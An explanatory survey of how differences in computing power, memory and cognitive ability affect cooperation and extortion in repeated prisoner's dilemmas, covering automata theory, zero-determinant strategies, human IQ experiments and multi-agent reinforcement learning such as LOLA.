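A large enough machine can win by trial and error. In Neyman's construction, B's machine guesses A's next n moves and the point where A's machine will start repeating itself. It plays the best reply to that guess and switches to another as soon as A departs from it. If A has ten states, a random guess has at least a 1 in 10,240 chance of being right, so a machine that stores many times that number of guesses will almost certainly find one that works. Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, showed that B needs about 2^n states to predict an n-state machine almost perfectly in matching pennies. With 1.999^n states, B still wins nearly every round, but a small gap from perfect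 prediction remains. Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, proved that a single machine with not many more than 2^n states can beat every n-state machine in all but finitely many rounds.

Counting states makes the threshold sound higher than it would be for real computers, as it does in games with a known end. B needs only about 1,000 bits of working memory to reach 2^1000 states, about the same amount needed to store the list of 1,000 random moves in A's program. So A, the weaker player, is safe roughly as long as B can't memorise A's whole program.

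The weaker player's defence also depends on the game rewarding unpredictability. *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (2009) describes a contest in which payoffs shrink with the time spent computing. The computationally stronger player can win in equilibrium by producing a number twice as large as the other player's.

### How hard a stronger player can punish

Results on zero-sum games matter for the prisoner's dilemma, even though it is not zero-sum, because they determine how far one player can hold down another's payoff. With the usual payoffs, a player can still secure 1 point a round by always defecting, a strategy that takes only one state and no randomness. Even an opponent who predicts every defection can do nothing worse than defect in return.

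A larger machine can't punish harder in this game. Neyman and Spencer state a folk theorem for machines of unequal size, and with these payoffs it gives the same set of long-run outcomes as for equal players. A gap in computing power neither rules out full cooperation nor makes it more likely.

In games with more than two players, several can combine against a weaker one. In one of Neyman's three-player examples, two players who randomise separately can hold the third down to 5 points, but if they coordinate their random moves they can hold it down to 4. They must hide this coordination from the victim, which Halpern and colleagues did with encryption. If the punishers have enough more memory than the victim, they can instead follow a shared pattern that is too long for the victim to recognise. According to *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory*, the amount of such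 coordination is at most proportional to the ratio of the punishers' memory to the victim's.

### The tyranny of the weak

Being the stronger player can even be a disadvantage. *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* (Itzhak Gilboa and Dov Samet, 1989) studies a player with unlimited computing power who faces a finite automaton. The automaton is assumed to be connected, meaning that the other player's moves can lead it from any state to any other, so no early mistake does permanent damage. The unlimited player then has a dominant strategy, which is to work out what the automaton does and play the best reply to it. The weaker player can exploit this by choosing an automaton against which the stronger player does best by conceding.

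For example, suppose B uses this four-state machine, starting in state 1:

| State | B's move | If A cooperates | If A defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate | Go to 2 | Go to 4 |
| 2 | Defect | Go to 1 | Stay |
| 3 | Defect | Go to 2 | Stay |
| 4 | Defect | Go to 3 | Stay |

If A always cooperates, B alternates between states 1 and 2. A earns 3 and 0 in turn, for an average of 1.5, while B earns 3 and 5, for an average of 4. If A defects in state 1, it earns 5 but must then cooperate for three rounds, earning 0 in each, before B cooperates again. That averages 1.25. Constant defection averages 1. However powerful A is, its best reply is to cooperate in every round, even though B exploits it in every second round.

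Gilboa and Samet call this blackmail. A would do better if it could credibly refuse any share below 3, because B would then gain nothing by choosing such a machine. But a player who always gives the best reply can't make that threat credible.

B has power because it cannot reconsider. *Incentive constraints in games with bounded memory* (Monte, 2014) analyses a coordination game in which the weaker player has limited memory but chooses the best available move at every point. The tyranny of the weak disappears in this game because the player's limited memory does not commit it to a course of action.

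A must also be able to discover what B's machine does, and Fortnow and Whang's *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* shows how hard this can be. If B's machine need not be connected, it might be grim trigger, and then a single experimental defection makes it defect forever. Even without that danger, learning can take a long time. The paper describes a machine that defects until the other player makes a secret sequence of moves, and only then cooperates. With 21 states the sequence can be 20 moves long, and whatever A does, at least one such sequence will be missing from A's first million moves.

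In matching pennies, by contrast, Fortnow and Whang's learner beats any finite automaton after a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the automaton's size. The learner remembers the whole game, so Ben-Porath's limit does not apply to it. An automaton in matching pennies has no reward to withhold, because an opponent who predicts its move wins the same point whether that move is heads or tails. In the prisoner's dilemma, the automaton's cooperation benefits the opponent, and the automaton can withhold it until the opponent passes a hidden test. Simple players are therefore harder to exploit in a dilemma than in a game of pure conflict.

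### Extortion

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson found a way for a player to enforce unequal terms while remembering only the previous round. Their zero-determinant strategies, named after a step in the proof where a determinant equals zero, fix a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs in an endlessly repeated game. Extortion is one such strategy. The table shows an extortioner whose gain above the 1 point a round that each player gets from mutual defection is three times the opponent's.

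| Last round | Points for extortioner, opponent | Extortioner's gain minus three times opponent's | Chance that extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3, 3 | 2 − 6 = −4 | 22/26 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0, 5 | −1 − 12 = −13 | 13/26 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 5, 0 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1, 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

To see why the relation holds, count a cooperative move as 1 and a defection as 0. After mutual cooperation, the extortioner's chance of cooperating goes from 1 to 22/26, a change of −4/26. After it exploits the opponent, the chance goes from 0 to 7/26. In every row, the change equals the third column divided by 26. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because the extortioner's cooperation rate cannot rise or fall forever. The third column must therefore average zero as well, whatever the opponent does. If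 E and O are the average payoffs of the extortioner and the opponent,

E − 1 = 3(O − 1).

An opponent that always defects keeps both players at 1 point a round. Always cooperating earns the opponent about 1.91, the most anyone can get against this strategy, and gives the extortioner about 3.73. An opponent that keeps adjusting its behaviour to earn more will therefore tend to end up cooperating fully on these terms.

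Press and Dyson argued that a player who recognises the extortion can respond by always defecting. That player loses about 0.91 points a round but deprives the extortioner of 2.73, which may be enough to make the extortioner offer better terms. They compared this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can refuse, as people sometimes do, leaving both with nothing. In an experiment published in 2014, Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski had people play against computer programs. The extortionate programs earned more than the people they faced, but those people held back some of their cooperation, and generous programs earned more overall than extortionate ones.

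A longer memory does not help the opponent escape extortion. Suppose the opponent bases its moves on the last 100 rounds. The extortioner responds only to the last round, so the long-run payoffs depend only on how often the opponent cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. An opponent that remembers only one round could cooperate at those same four rates, and both players would earn the same long-run payoffs. Press and Dyson's proof applies the same argument to any fixed short-memory strategy.

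The proof compares the payoffs of different strategies but does not address how a player finds a good one. A player has to track the other player's responses over many rounds to learn that it is facing an extortioner. Memory also helps when the other player's strategy might change, or when there are many possible opponents that each call for a different reply.

### Why extortion rarely takes over

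When two extortioners meet, each enforces the relation against the other, and both relations hold only if each player averages 1 point. Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze pointed out in 2013 that this makes extortion unstable in an evolving population, because a strategy that becomes common has to play against itself.

Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin studied generous zero-determinant strategies, which accept the larger share of any loss. One of them always cooperates after mutual cooperation or after exploiting the other player, cooperates one time in eight after being exploited, and one time in four after mutual defection. It falls short of the 3 points for mutual cooperation by twice as much as its opponent does. Combining this relation with the extortioner's gives these averages:

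| | Against an extortioner | Against a generous player |
|---|---|---|
| Extortioner earns | 1 | 2.2 |
| Generous player earns | 1.4 | 3 |

When an extortioner plays a generous player, the extortioner earns 2.2 and the generous player 1.4. But against either kind of opponent, a generous player earns more than an extortioner would. In a group of at least five where everyone plays everyone else, the generous players average more than the extortioners in any mixture of the two. In a group of two, the extortioner earns more. Stewart and Plotkin found the same pattern when they allowed many other strategies, with selection favouring generosity except in very small populations.

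Extortion does better when the two sides belong to separate populations, such as a host species and the microbes that live in it, because extortioners then never play each other. Hilbe, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found in 2013 that the slower-evolving population benefits. The faster-evolving population adapts to the slower one's strategy, like Gilboa and Samet's unlimited player.

### Different sets of strategies

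In most evolutionary models, all players choose from the same set of strategies. *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces*, by Laura Schmid, Hilbe, Krishnendu Chatterjee and Nowak, drops this assumption. Pairs of players learn while playing an infinitely repeated donation game, and each player can explore only one of three sets of strategies: unconditional, reactive-1 or memory-1.

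Players with fewer available strategies often do better. When payoff differences only weakly influence which strategies players adopt, unconditional players do better than reactive and memory-1 players. When the influence is moderate, reactive players do better than memory-1 players. Memory-1 players do best only when the influence is strong and the cost of cooperation is low relative to its benefit.

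Schmid and colleagues also found that the choice between sets can itself be a social dilemma. The two players earn the most together if both explore a larger set, but each gains by using a smaller one. Extra memory can therefore help a pair cooperate even though the player with more memory earns less than the other. This is consistent with Glynatsi and colleagues' simulations, where longer memory was beneficial when everyone's memory grew at once.

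### Exploitation or unequal terms

A player in the prisoner's dilemma can earn less than 1 point a round in the long run only by continuing to cooperate with someone who mostly defects. Always defecting prevents this and takes very little ability, so a large gap in computing power does not by itself cause this kind of exploitation. It happens only to a player that cooperates unconditionally or is too slow to notice that the other player has stopped reciprocating. A more capable opponent is dangerous to such a player because it is more likely to discover the weakness.

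If both players are willing to defect, neither will accept an average of less than 1 point per round. One player can still average as much as 4.33 points while leaving the other 1, by defecting in two thirds of the rounds while the other always cooperates. Which player gets the larger share depends on who can commit to terms and who adapts to them. A player skilled at finding best replies tends to accept poor terms when the other can't or won't change. But the player can also use that skill to recognise an opponent who adapts, and can then win the larger share by committing to a demand. A powerful player can make this commitment by running a four-state machine, provided the other player believes it won't switch.

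A high cooperation rate can hide such inequality. When an opponent always cooperates with the extortioner above, 82% of all moves are cooperative, yet the extortioner earns almost twice as much. Judging a match between players of unequal capability therefore requires measuring both how often they cooperate and how the points are divided.

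## Cognitive ability and cooperation in human experiments

Theorists make a player more capable by giving it more states, memory or speed. Experimenters with human subjects usually measure capability with a test score, which probably reflects several abilities at once. Human subjects also learn from one match to the next, which most theoretical players do not do.

### Comparing universities

Jones (2008), in *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, compared repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at many universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for each additional 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, an American college entrance test. Jones suggested that more intelligent groups implicitly follow Robert Axelrod's advice to be patient and perceptive.

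The result held up in several robustness tests, but a comparison between universities is weak evidence about the effect of ability. Students at selective universities differ from others in many ways, any of which could explain the result. A university's average score may also differ from the scores of the students who took part. Even if ability is the cause, the comparison tells us little about how it affects cooperation.

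### Sorting students by ability

In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, a 2016 working paper that the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 2019, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos grouped University of Warwick students by cognitive ability. The students first took a Raven test, which asks for the missing piece in a series of visual patterns. Two days later, those who had scored above the median played in one session and the rest in another. The researchers didn't explain the grouping, and of about 100 students they asked afterwards, only one or two guessed that it had to do with intelligence. The groups were otherwise similar, including in personality.

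In the main comparison, 130 students played a series of matches with δ = 0.75, each with a new random partner. Mutual cooperation earned each player 48 points and mutual defection 25, while defecting against a cooperator earned 50 and being exploited earned 12. Defecting against a reciprocator gained 2 points immediately, but lost 23 points a round for an expected three more rounds if the partner then defected for good. Grim trigger therefore does better than always defect if at least 16% of partners reciprocate.

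The higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups cooperated at similar rates in the first five matches. After that, cooperation rose to between 80% and 90% in the higher-scoring groups and stayed at about 40% in the lower-scoring groups. An estimated 44% of the lower-scoring students always defected in their last five matches, compared with 4% of the higher-scoring students. Even among lower-scoring students, constant defection earned an average of 29.0 points a round, less than the 36.4 a reciprocating strategy would have earned.

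Part of the final gap came from practice, because the higher-scoring students decided faster and so played more matches during the session. When Proto and colleagues compared the groups after equal numbers of matches, the shares of constant defectors were 21% and 43%.

### Where the gap shrank

To test whether higher-scoring students were simply more cooperative people, the researchers ran the experiment with another 110 students at δ = 0.5, where the future matters less. If they were, they should still have cooperated more than lower-scoring students. Cooperation was low in both groups, except in one of the four higher-scoring sessions, where it rose. The researchers treated that session as an anomaly. Some gap may have remained, however, since they estimated that 60% of the higher-scoring students and 77% of the lower-scoring ones were always defecting by the end.

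Full cooperation is still an equilibrium and risk dominant at δ = 0.5, but now it is worthwhile only if at least 38% of partners reciprocate. About 40% of the higher-scoring students and 23% of the lower-scoring students reciprocated. Defection was therefore the better reply in the lower-scoring groups and about as good as reciprocating in the higher-scoring groups.

The researchers also tried three other games with δ = 0.75. In the stag hunt, players earn 48 points each if both choose "stag", but a player who chooses stag alone earns nothing. Choosing "hare" always earns 25. In the battle of the sexes, players earn points only if they coordinate, and then one gets 48 and the other 25, so the fair solution is to take turns. In a modified version, they can compromise on 48 each, but a player who breaks the compromise gets 52 and leaves the other with 12.

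A "lapse" in the table is a move that breaks an established pattern, such as defecting right after mutual cooperation.

| Game | Immediate gain from a lapse | Lapse rate, all students | Link between lower scores and lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 points | 2.5% | Strong |
| Battle of the sexes with compromise | 4 points | 7.4% | Strong |
| Stag hunt | None | 0.8% | Not significant |
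| Battle of the sexes | None | 1.9% | Weak |

In the stag hunt, both groups soon settled on stag. In the ordinary battle of the sexes, the two groups coordinated equally often, although the higher-scoring students took turns more. The higher-scoring groups did clearly better only in the two games with a temptation.

Proto and colleagues formed their explanation after seeing the prisoner's dilemma results, so those results can't count as a test of it. They then chose the other games to test it, which makes the pattern in the table more convincing.

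### Consistency and kindness

They argue that ability matters when a player has to weigh a present gain against a larger future loss. They compare the lapses to "goal neglect", in which people can state a rule but still fail to apply it. John Duncan and colleagues had found such neglect to be more common among people with lower test scores. A student may intend to reciprocate but still take the extra 2 points. Each lapse provokes retaliation and makes later partners more suspicious, so a small difference in lapses can grow into a large difference in cooperation.

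General carelessness would explain the results less well, because it should also have shown up in the games without a temptation. The size of the loss from a lapse does not explain them either, because the researchers estimated that it was about the same in the prisoner's dilemma as in the ordinary battle of the sexes, where ability mattered less. But we cannot tell from the moves alone whether a student forgot the plan or deliberately put too little weight on later rounds.

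The higher-scoring students showed little sign of being kinder. They did not cooperate more in the first round, and they were no more likely to agree that they cooperated because it was right or made them feel nice. They also punished defection at least as reliably as the other students.

When the researchers sorted 114 other students by agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust, the more agreeable groups cooperated about 10 percentage points more in the first round, but most of that lead faded with experience. When they sorted by conscientiousness, the more conscientious groups unexpectedly cooperated less. The researchers traced this to caution, which makes people reluctant to risk being exploited.

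### Mixed groups and errors

In *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022) repeated the experiment in Heidelberg with 214 participants, the same payoffs and δ = 0.75. The higher-scoring groups again learned to cooperate more, so the result held in another country, though the same team ran both experiments.

About half of the participants played in groups of mixed ability. Over the first 20 matches, participants in the higher-scoring sessions cooperated 10 percentage points more than those in the mixed sessions and earned 2.5 points more per round. Those in the lower-scoring sessions cooperated 22 percentage points less than those in the mixed sessions and earned 5.6 points less per round. Mixing therefore raised average earnings but lowered those of the higher-scoring players. After 20 matches, cooperation in the mixed sessions no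 longer differed significantly from cooperation in the higher-scoring ones, but it was still 22 percentage points higher than in the lower-scoring ones.

The researchers modelled each participant's strategy as an automaton and estimated how often the participant made errors in following it. An error in transition puts the player in the wrong state, as when a tit-for-tat player loses track of what the partner just did. An error in action is a wrong move made in the right state.

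| Estimate | Higher-scoring sessions | Mixed sessions | Lower-scoring sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in action | 2.8% | 3.8% | 7.1% |
| Errors in transition | 1.5% | 1.8% | 2.7% |
| Play that fits always defect | 6% | 11% | 29% |

If errors in action are independent, two players from the higher-scoring sessions have about an 80% chance of finishing a four-round match without an error, compared with about 55% for two players from the lower-scoring sessions.

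More frequent errors also favour harsher strategies. Always defect is the best reply to itself at any error rate, but errors reduce what two reciprocators can earn together. In the researchers' evolutionary model, the more often players err, the more reciprocators a population must start with for cooperation to spread. Tit-for-tat has an advantage over grim trigger when errors are rare, because it can recover from them, but it loses that advantage as errors become common.

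The experiment fits this prediction. Higher-scoring participants were less likely to cooperate after a partner's one-sided defection when they played in mixed groups than when they played among themselves. Lower-scoring participants made fewer errors in action in mixed groups than among themselves (4.2% compared with 7.1%), perhaps because the harsher punishment made them pay more attention.

People respond differently to errors that are nobody's fault than to a partner's own mistakes. Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber found that players become more forgiving when the experimenter changes some of their moves at random. Proto and colleagues suggest that punishing a partner makes sense only if it can make the partner more careful.

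The link between test scores and errors is modest. Ten more IQ points were associated with about 1.1 percentage points fewer errors in action, a result of borderline significance, and 0.5 points fewer errors in transition. Practice also reduced errors in action, which fell in the lower-scoring sessions from 9.0% in the first half to 3.8% in the second, but the always-defect strategy still fitted about 24% of play. In the model, early errors can push a group so far towards defection that it doesn't recover when its members become more careful, which may explain why defection persisted.

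### Less consistent evidence

In *Average player traits as predictors of cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel (2014) found that pairs with a higher average Raven score cooperated more in a ten-round game at George Mason University. Higher-scoring individuals were also more likely to keep cooperation going in the second round. Players knew which round was last, so ability might have been expected to reduce cooperation. But each participant played only one match, and people usually need many matches to learn to defect earlier.

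Earlier studies that Al-Ubaydli and colleagues review gave mixed results. In a 150-round game in 1974, Kenneth Terhune found a nonsignificant correlation of 0.1 between a pair's average cognitive ability score and mutual cooperation. Nancy Segal and Scott Hershberger found a significant correlation of 0.31 in 1999, but their players were twins who knew they were playing each other.

Studies of individuals have mostly found weak links between cognitive ability and cooperation, or none. Jacob Hirsh and Jordan Peterson found no significant relationship in a ten-round game, and Richard Yi and colleagues found none when people played against a computer that used either tit-for-tat or random moves. Players had no reason to cooperate with the random opponent, so no link would be expected there. The tit-for-tat result is harder to reconcile with the findings of Proto and colleagues, although Yi's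 participants earned no money for playing well.

Sean Duffy and John Smith varied people's available cognitive capacity instead of comparing people with different scores. They had participants in a four-player dilemma memorise either a two-digit or a seven-digit number. They found limited evidence that those given two digits cooperated more in the early rounds and then moved to mutual defection faster in the last five. One would expect this if spare capacity helps people see both the value of future cooperation and that the game is about to end.

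Experiments with one-round games, where players have no future rounds to consider, give mixed results on whether more intelligent people cooperate less. In *Intelligent People Defect More in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2013), Kanazawa and Fontaine reported that more intelligent people were more likely to defect. They suggest that intelligence helps people grasp the unfamiliar idea of an anonymous encounter without consequences. Stephen Burks and colleagues found that trainee truck drivers with higher scores on cognitive tests were more likely to trust a stranger with money in a one-round game where the players moved in turn.

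Cooperation also depends on what players know about each other's ability. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, found that revealing players' intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because higher-scoring players trusted lower-scoring partners less. In two of the Warwick sessions, students learned their own score and the session's average, and cooperation did not seem to change, so the loss of trust may depend on players knowing that their own partner scored lower.

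### From students to artificial agents

The effect of errors on payoffs doesn't depend on human psychology. Any two reciprocating agents that make fewer errors will keep more of the gains from cooperation and have less reason to punish harshly. Greater capability should therefore help if it makes agents more consistent, but only those with cooperative strategies.

The correlation with test scores is much less likely to carry over to AI systems. The Heidelberg participants had IQs between 76 and 127, and all of them earned money for their points. Changing an AI system's training can alter both its abilities and its aims, and these experiments give no evidence about what would happen then.

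The students' learning also makes them hard to compare with language models. The gap between the groups appeared only after several matches, and test scores predicted nothing in the first. A language model that starts every match afresh is always in the position of a student in the first match. An agent that remembers earlier matches or trains on them would be a closer comparison. If such agents can also tell which model they are facing, Lambrecht and colleagues' result raises the possibility that a stronger agent will distrust a weaker one before the weaker one has done anything wrong.

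## Network size and learning in reinforcement learning agents

Reinforcement learning agents learn from one match to the next, as the students did, and researchers can change the agents' abilities one at a time. Such an agent tries different moves and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn more. In Q-learning, one common method, the agent estimates how many points each move will eventually earn in each situation. After every move, it adjusts the estimate towards the points it just received plus the discounted value of what follows. It usually chooses the move with the highest estimate but sometimes picks one at random to explore. Policy gradient methods instead adjust the probabilities of the moves directly to increase the expected total points.

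### Learning side by side

Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that every Q-learner they tested learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy. Playing against another learner was harder because the opponent's behaviour kept changing. The agents that saw more past rounds and explored for longer did best. Agents that stored their estimates in a lookup table also did better than those with recurrent neural networks, which can in theory remember events from any number of rounds ago.

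Most reinforcement learning agents in repeated games learn independently, each treating the other as part of its environment. Suppose two independent learners start by choosing at random. Because neither reacts yet to what the other does, defecting earns more, just as in a single round. Both learn to defect, and then neither gains by being the only one to cooperate. Neither agent takes into account that its defection is teaching the other to defect.

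*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) shows how strong this tendency is. Each agent's strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The researchers told each agent exactly which small changes to its probabilities would raise its total score. Mutual cooperation scored −1 a round and mutual defection −2, with a discount factor of 0.96. Over 50 training runs, two independent learners averaged −1.98 points a round, which is almost constant defection.

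Independent learners can escape defection under some conditions. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) studies two copies of a Q-learner that share one table of estimates and remember one round. Both copies start by always defecting, and their estimate for defection falls towards its true value. If their untested estimate for cooperation is higher than that true value, both eventually switch to cooperation at the same time and earn the reward for it. They alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection for a while before settling on win-stay lose-shift.

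Win-stay lose-shift cannot hold under the usual payoffs, because defecting against it gains 2 points and loses only 2 in the next round, which the agent discounts. If defecting against a cooperator earned 4 points instead of 5, the strategy could hold at any discount factor above 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.6, the proof would then require the initial estimate of the value of cooperating to lie between 2.5 and about 4.4 after mutual defection, and between about 4.4 and 7.5 after mutual cooperation. Exploration must also be rare. In simulations with different payoffs, cooperation disappeared when the agents chose the move with the lower estimate 20% of the time.

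The proof also relies on the copies switching together, although Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations in which separate learners still cooperated most of the time. In *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dolgopolov proves that, for a wide class of such algorithms, how the learning rate relates to the payoffs determines whether the players learn to cooperate or defect. Cooperation can therefore depend on technical settings that have little to do with the agents' capability.

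### Gathering and Wolfpack

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating and defecting are equally easy, since each takes one move. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, pointed out that real cooperation and defection usually take many actions, which agents have to learn. They built two simple video games, each played by two independent agents that used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network replaces the table of estimates. The agents saw part of a grid and could move, turn, stand still or, in one of the games, fire a beam. A match lasted 1,000 steps.

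In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each, and each apple grows back after a set time. The agents can also fire a beam, and an agent hit twice is removed from the game for a while. Hitting the other agent earns no points, but removing it leaves the attacker alone with the apples. Leibo and colleagues therefore measured defection by how often an agent fired its beam while both were in play. After 40 million training steps, the agents were more aggressive when apples were scarce and when removal lasted longer.

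In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one catches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. Defection means hunting alone, and its score is 2 minus the average number of wolves present at a capture, so it is 0 if the wolves were always together and 1 if they were always apart. Wolves hunted together more when the bonus for a joint capture was larger and when they could be further apart and still share it.

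To check that these games were social dilemmas, the researchers took agents that had learned to cooperate in one setting and agents that had learned to defect in another, had them play each other, and used their average scores as the four payoffs of a one-round game. Most of the dilemmas they found in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas. Wolfpack produced prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and games of chicken. In chicken, defecting is the better choice against a cooperator, but mutual defection is the worst result for both.

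They then changed the agents themselves:

| Change to the agents | Defection in Gathering | Defection in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| More weight on future rewards | Rose | Rose |
| More stored experience to learn from | Fell | Fell |
| Larger neural network | Rose | Fell |

In Gathering, a patient agent is more willing to attack, because firing the beam takes time it could spend collecting apples and the benefit comes later, when the rival is gone. Patience has the opposite effect between two grim trigger players, where it supports cooperation.

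### Does a larger network favour the harder policy?

Leibo and colleagues explain the opposite effects of network size by how hard each behaviour is to learn. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples while almost ignoring its rival, but attacking requires aiming at a moving target. In Wolfpack, a wolf can hunt alone while ignoring its partner, but a joint hunt requires the two to find each other first, or one to wait near the prey for the other. On this view, a small network learns the easier behaviour, and a larger one can also learn the harder behaviour, which is defection in Gathering and cooperation in Wolfpack.

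The researchers did not test this explanation separately, and a comparison of two network sizes in two games is weak evidence for it. A direct test would change only the difficulty and keep the payoffs the same. For example, a beam wide enough to need no aiming would make attacks easy to learn. If the explanation is right, agents with small networks should then become about as aggressive as those with large ones.

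Their results on stored experience only partly fit the explanation. More experience should also help an agent learn difficult behaviour, and in Wolfpack it did increase cooperation, but in Gathering it reduced aggression. The researchers suggest that experience helps agents dodge the beam more than it helps them aim it. That is plausible, but it means that to predict the effect of better learning, we need to know which skills improve most as well as whether cooperation or defection is harder.

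The harder behaviour must also be worth learning. When apples were very plentiful, even patient agents did not learn to attack, because they could not have collected the extra apples fast enough. A larger network may therefore help agents find whichever behaviour earns the most reward against the other agent. That behaviour can be cooperation in a stag hunt, but it is usually defection in a prisoner's dilemma played by independent learners. The experiment does not separate this explanation from the one based on difficulty, because the harder behaviour often also earned more reward.

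Foerster and colleagues' independent learners learned to defect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, even though they needed only five numbers to represent tit-for-tat. A larger network would not have solved their problem, which was that they ignored their own effect on what the other agent learned. Larger networks should help if the main obstacle is that reciprocating is harder than always defecting, since it depends on what happened before. Language models are vastly larger than these learners and can already carry out tit-for-tat, so any effect of size on their cooperation probably has a different cause.

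### Anticipating the other agent's learning

Foerster and colleagues designed an algorithm called LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) to take this effect into account. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two players' strategies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected total rewards. An independent learner changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). LOLA changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the change player 2 is about to make.

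LOLA assumes that player 2 is an independent learner, so that Δθ₂ = η ∂V₂/∂θ₂, where η is the size of player 2's learning steps. For small steps, LOLA then changes θ₁ in proportion to

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η (∂V₁/∂θ₂)(∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

An independent learner uses only the term before the plus sign. The term after it multiplies player 1's gain from a change in player 2's strategy by player 1's influence on how that strategy will change.

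A donation game in which cooperating costs 1 point and gives the other player 3 shows why this leads to reciprocity. Player 2 cooperates with probability x in every round. Player 1 cooperates with probability p if player 2 cooperated in the last round and q if player 2 defected, so player 1's overall cooperation rate is y = xp + (1 − x)q. Their average payoffs are

V₁ = 3x − y and V₂ = 3y − x.

If x is fixed, player 1 only loses by cooperating, so an independent learner lowers both p and q. But player 2's payoff changes with x at a rate of 3(p − q) − 1, so player 1 can make cooperation more attractive to player 2 by raising p and lowering q.

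Suppose x, p and q all start at one half. Independent learning lowers both p and q at a rate of 0.5. LOLA adds 9η to the rate of change of p and subtracts 9η from that of q. If η is 0.1, p rises at a rate of 0.4 and q falls at a rate of 1.4, which moves player 1 towards tit-for-tat. Once p exceeds q by more than one third, player 2 earns more by cooperating and learns to do so.

In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, two LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat. The table gives the average points per round for the agent named in each row. "Second-order LOLA" assumes that its opponent also uses LOLA.

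| | Against independent learner | Against LOLA | Against second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learner | −1.99 | −1.54 | −1.46 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 | −1.14 |

When only one agent used LOLA, both did better than two independent learners, but the LOLA agent gained more. Each agent therefore had a reason to adopt LOLA whatever the other did. Against a LOLA agent, a second-order agent did worse than ordinary LOLA would have, scoring −1.17 rather than −1.04.

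In another game, a red and a blue agent pick up coins. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Independent learners took coins regardless of colour. LOLA agents used the same type of neural network, but about 80% of the coins they took were their own colour, so the improvement came from the learning rule, not a larger network. The share fell to about 60% when the agents had to infer each other's strategies from their behaviour instead of reading them directly.

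*COLA* (2022) points out a flaw in LOLA and proposes a successor. LOLA assumes that its opponent is an independent learner, which is wrong when two LOLA agents meet. Each tries to steer the other without expecting the other to steer it. COLA removes this inconsistency. *LOQA* (2024) describes another successor, which combines LOLA with a more stable method.

### From extortion to cooperation

Two agents that each try to steer the other for their own benefit can end up cooperating. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) traced this cooperation to extortion. They trained "learning-aware" agents on long series of matches against the same opponent, so that each agent could see how its opponent changed between matches. "Naive" agents saw only the current match and adjusted their strategies after each match.

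Against naive agents, the learning-aware agents learned to extort, much like Press and Dyson's strategies. They rewarded cooperation just enough for the naive agent to learn to cooperate more, and kept the larger share of the points. When two agents that had learned to extort then trained against each other, both became more cooperative, because an extortioner's opponent earns the most by cooperating. They eventually stopped extorting and cooperated with each other.

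This path to cooperation depended on less capable agents. Groups that mixed learning-aware and naive agents learned to cooperate, even if they started by always defecting. Groups of only learning-aware agents kept defecting because they could not observe a naive agent learning and discover how to influence it. But once agents had learned to extort naive opponents, they could reach cooperation without any naive agents present. Making every agent more capable may therefore hinder cooperation if none of them has yet learned to reward it.

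Payoffs also fell when LOLA agents looked further ahead. Agents that predicted a few of their opponent's learning steps cooperated, but those that predicted many tried to extort each other rather than returning to constant defection. Each expected the other to keep adapting until it gave in. The agents did better again when the researchers made them also learn from the opponent's current strategy.

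Meulemans and colleagues then tested a game with more complicated actions, in which two agents harvest apples that grow only if an agent cleans a nearby river. The agents can also temporarily freeze each other. Learning-aware agents that had trained in a mixed group froze each other less and shared the cleaning more fairly than agents trained with earlier methods. When their partner was naive, they left more of the cleaning to it.

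### Learning about the opponent within a match

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that agents can learn to cooperate in this way without separate groups of naive and learning-aware agents. Their agents were sequence models, networks that read the whole record of the match so far. Each agent played half of its matches against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy whose probabilities of cooperating after each outcome were chosen at random. The agents had to work out during the match which kind of opponent they faced. The learning agents learned to cooperate with each other in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma.

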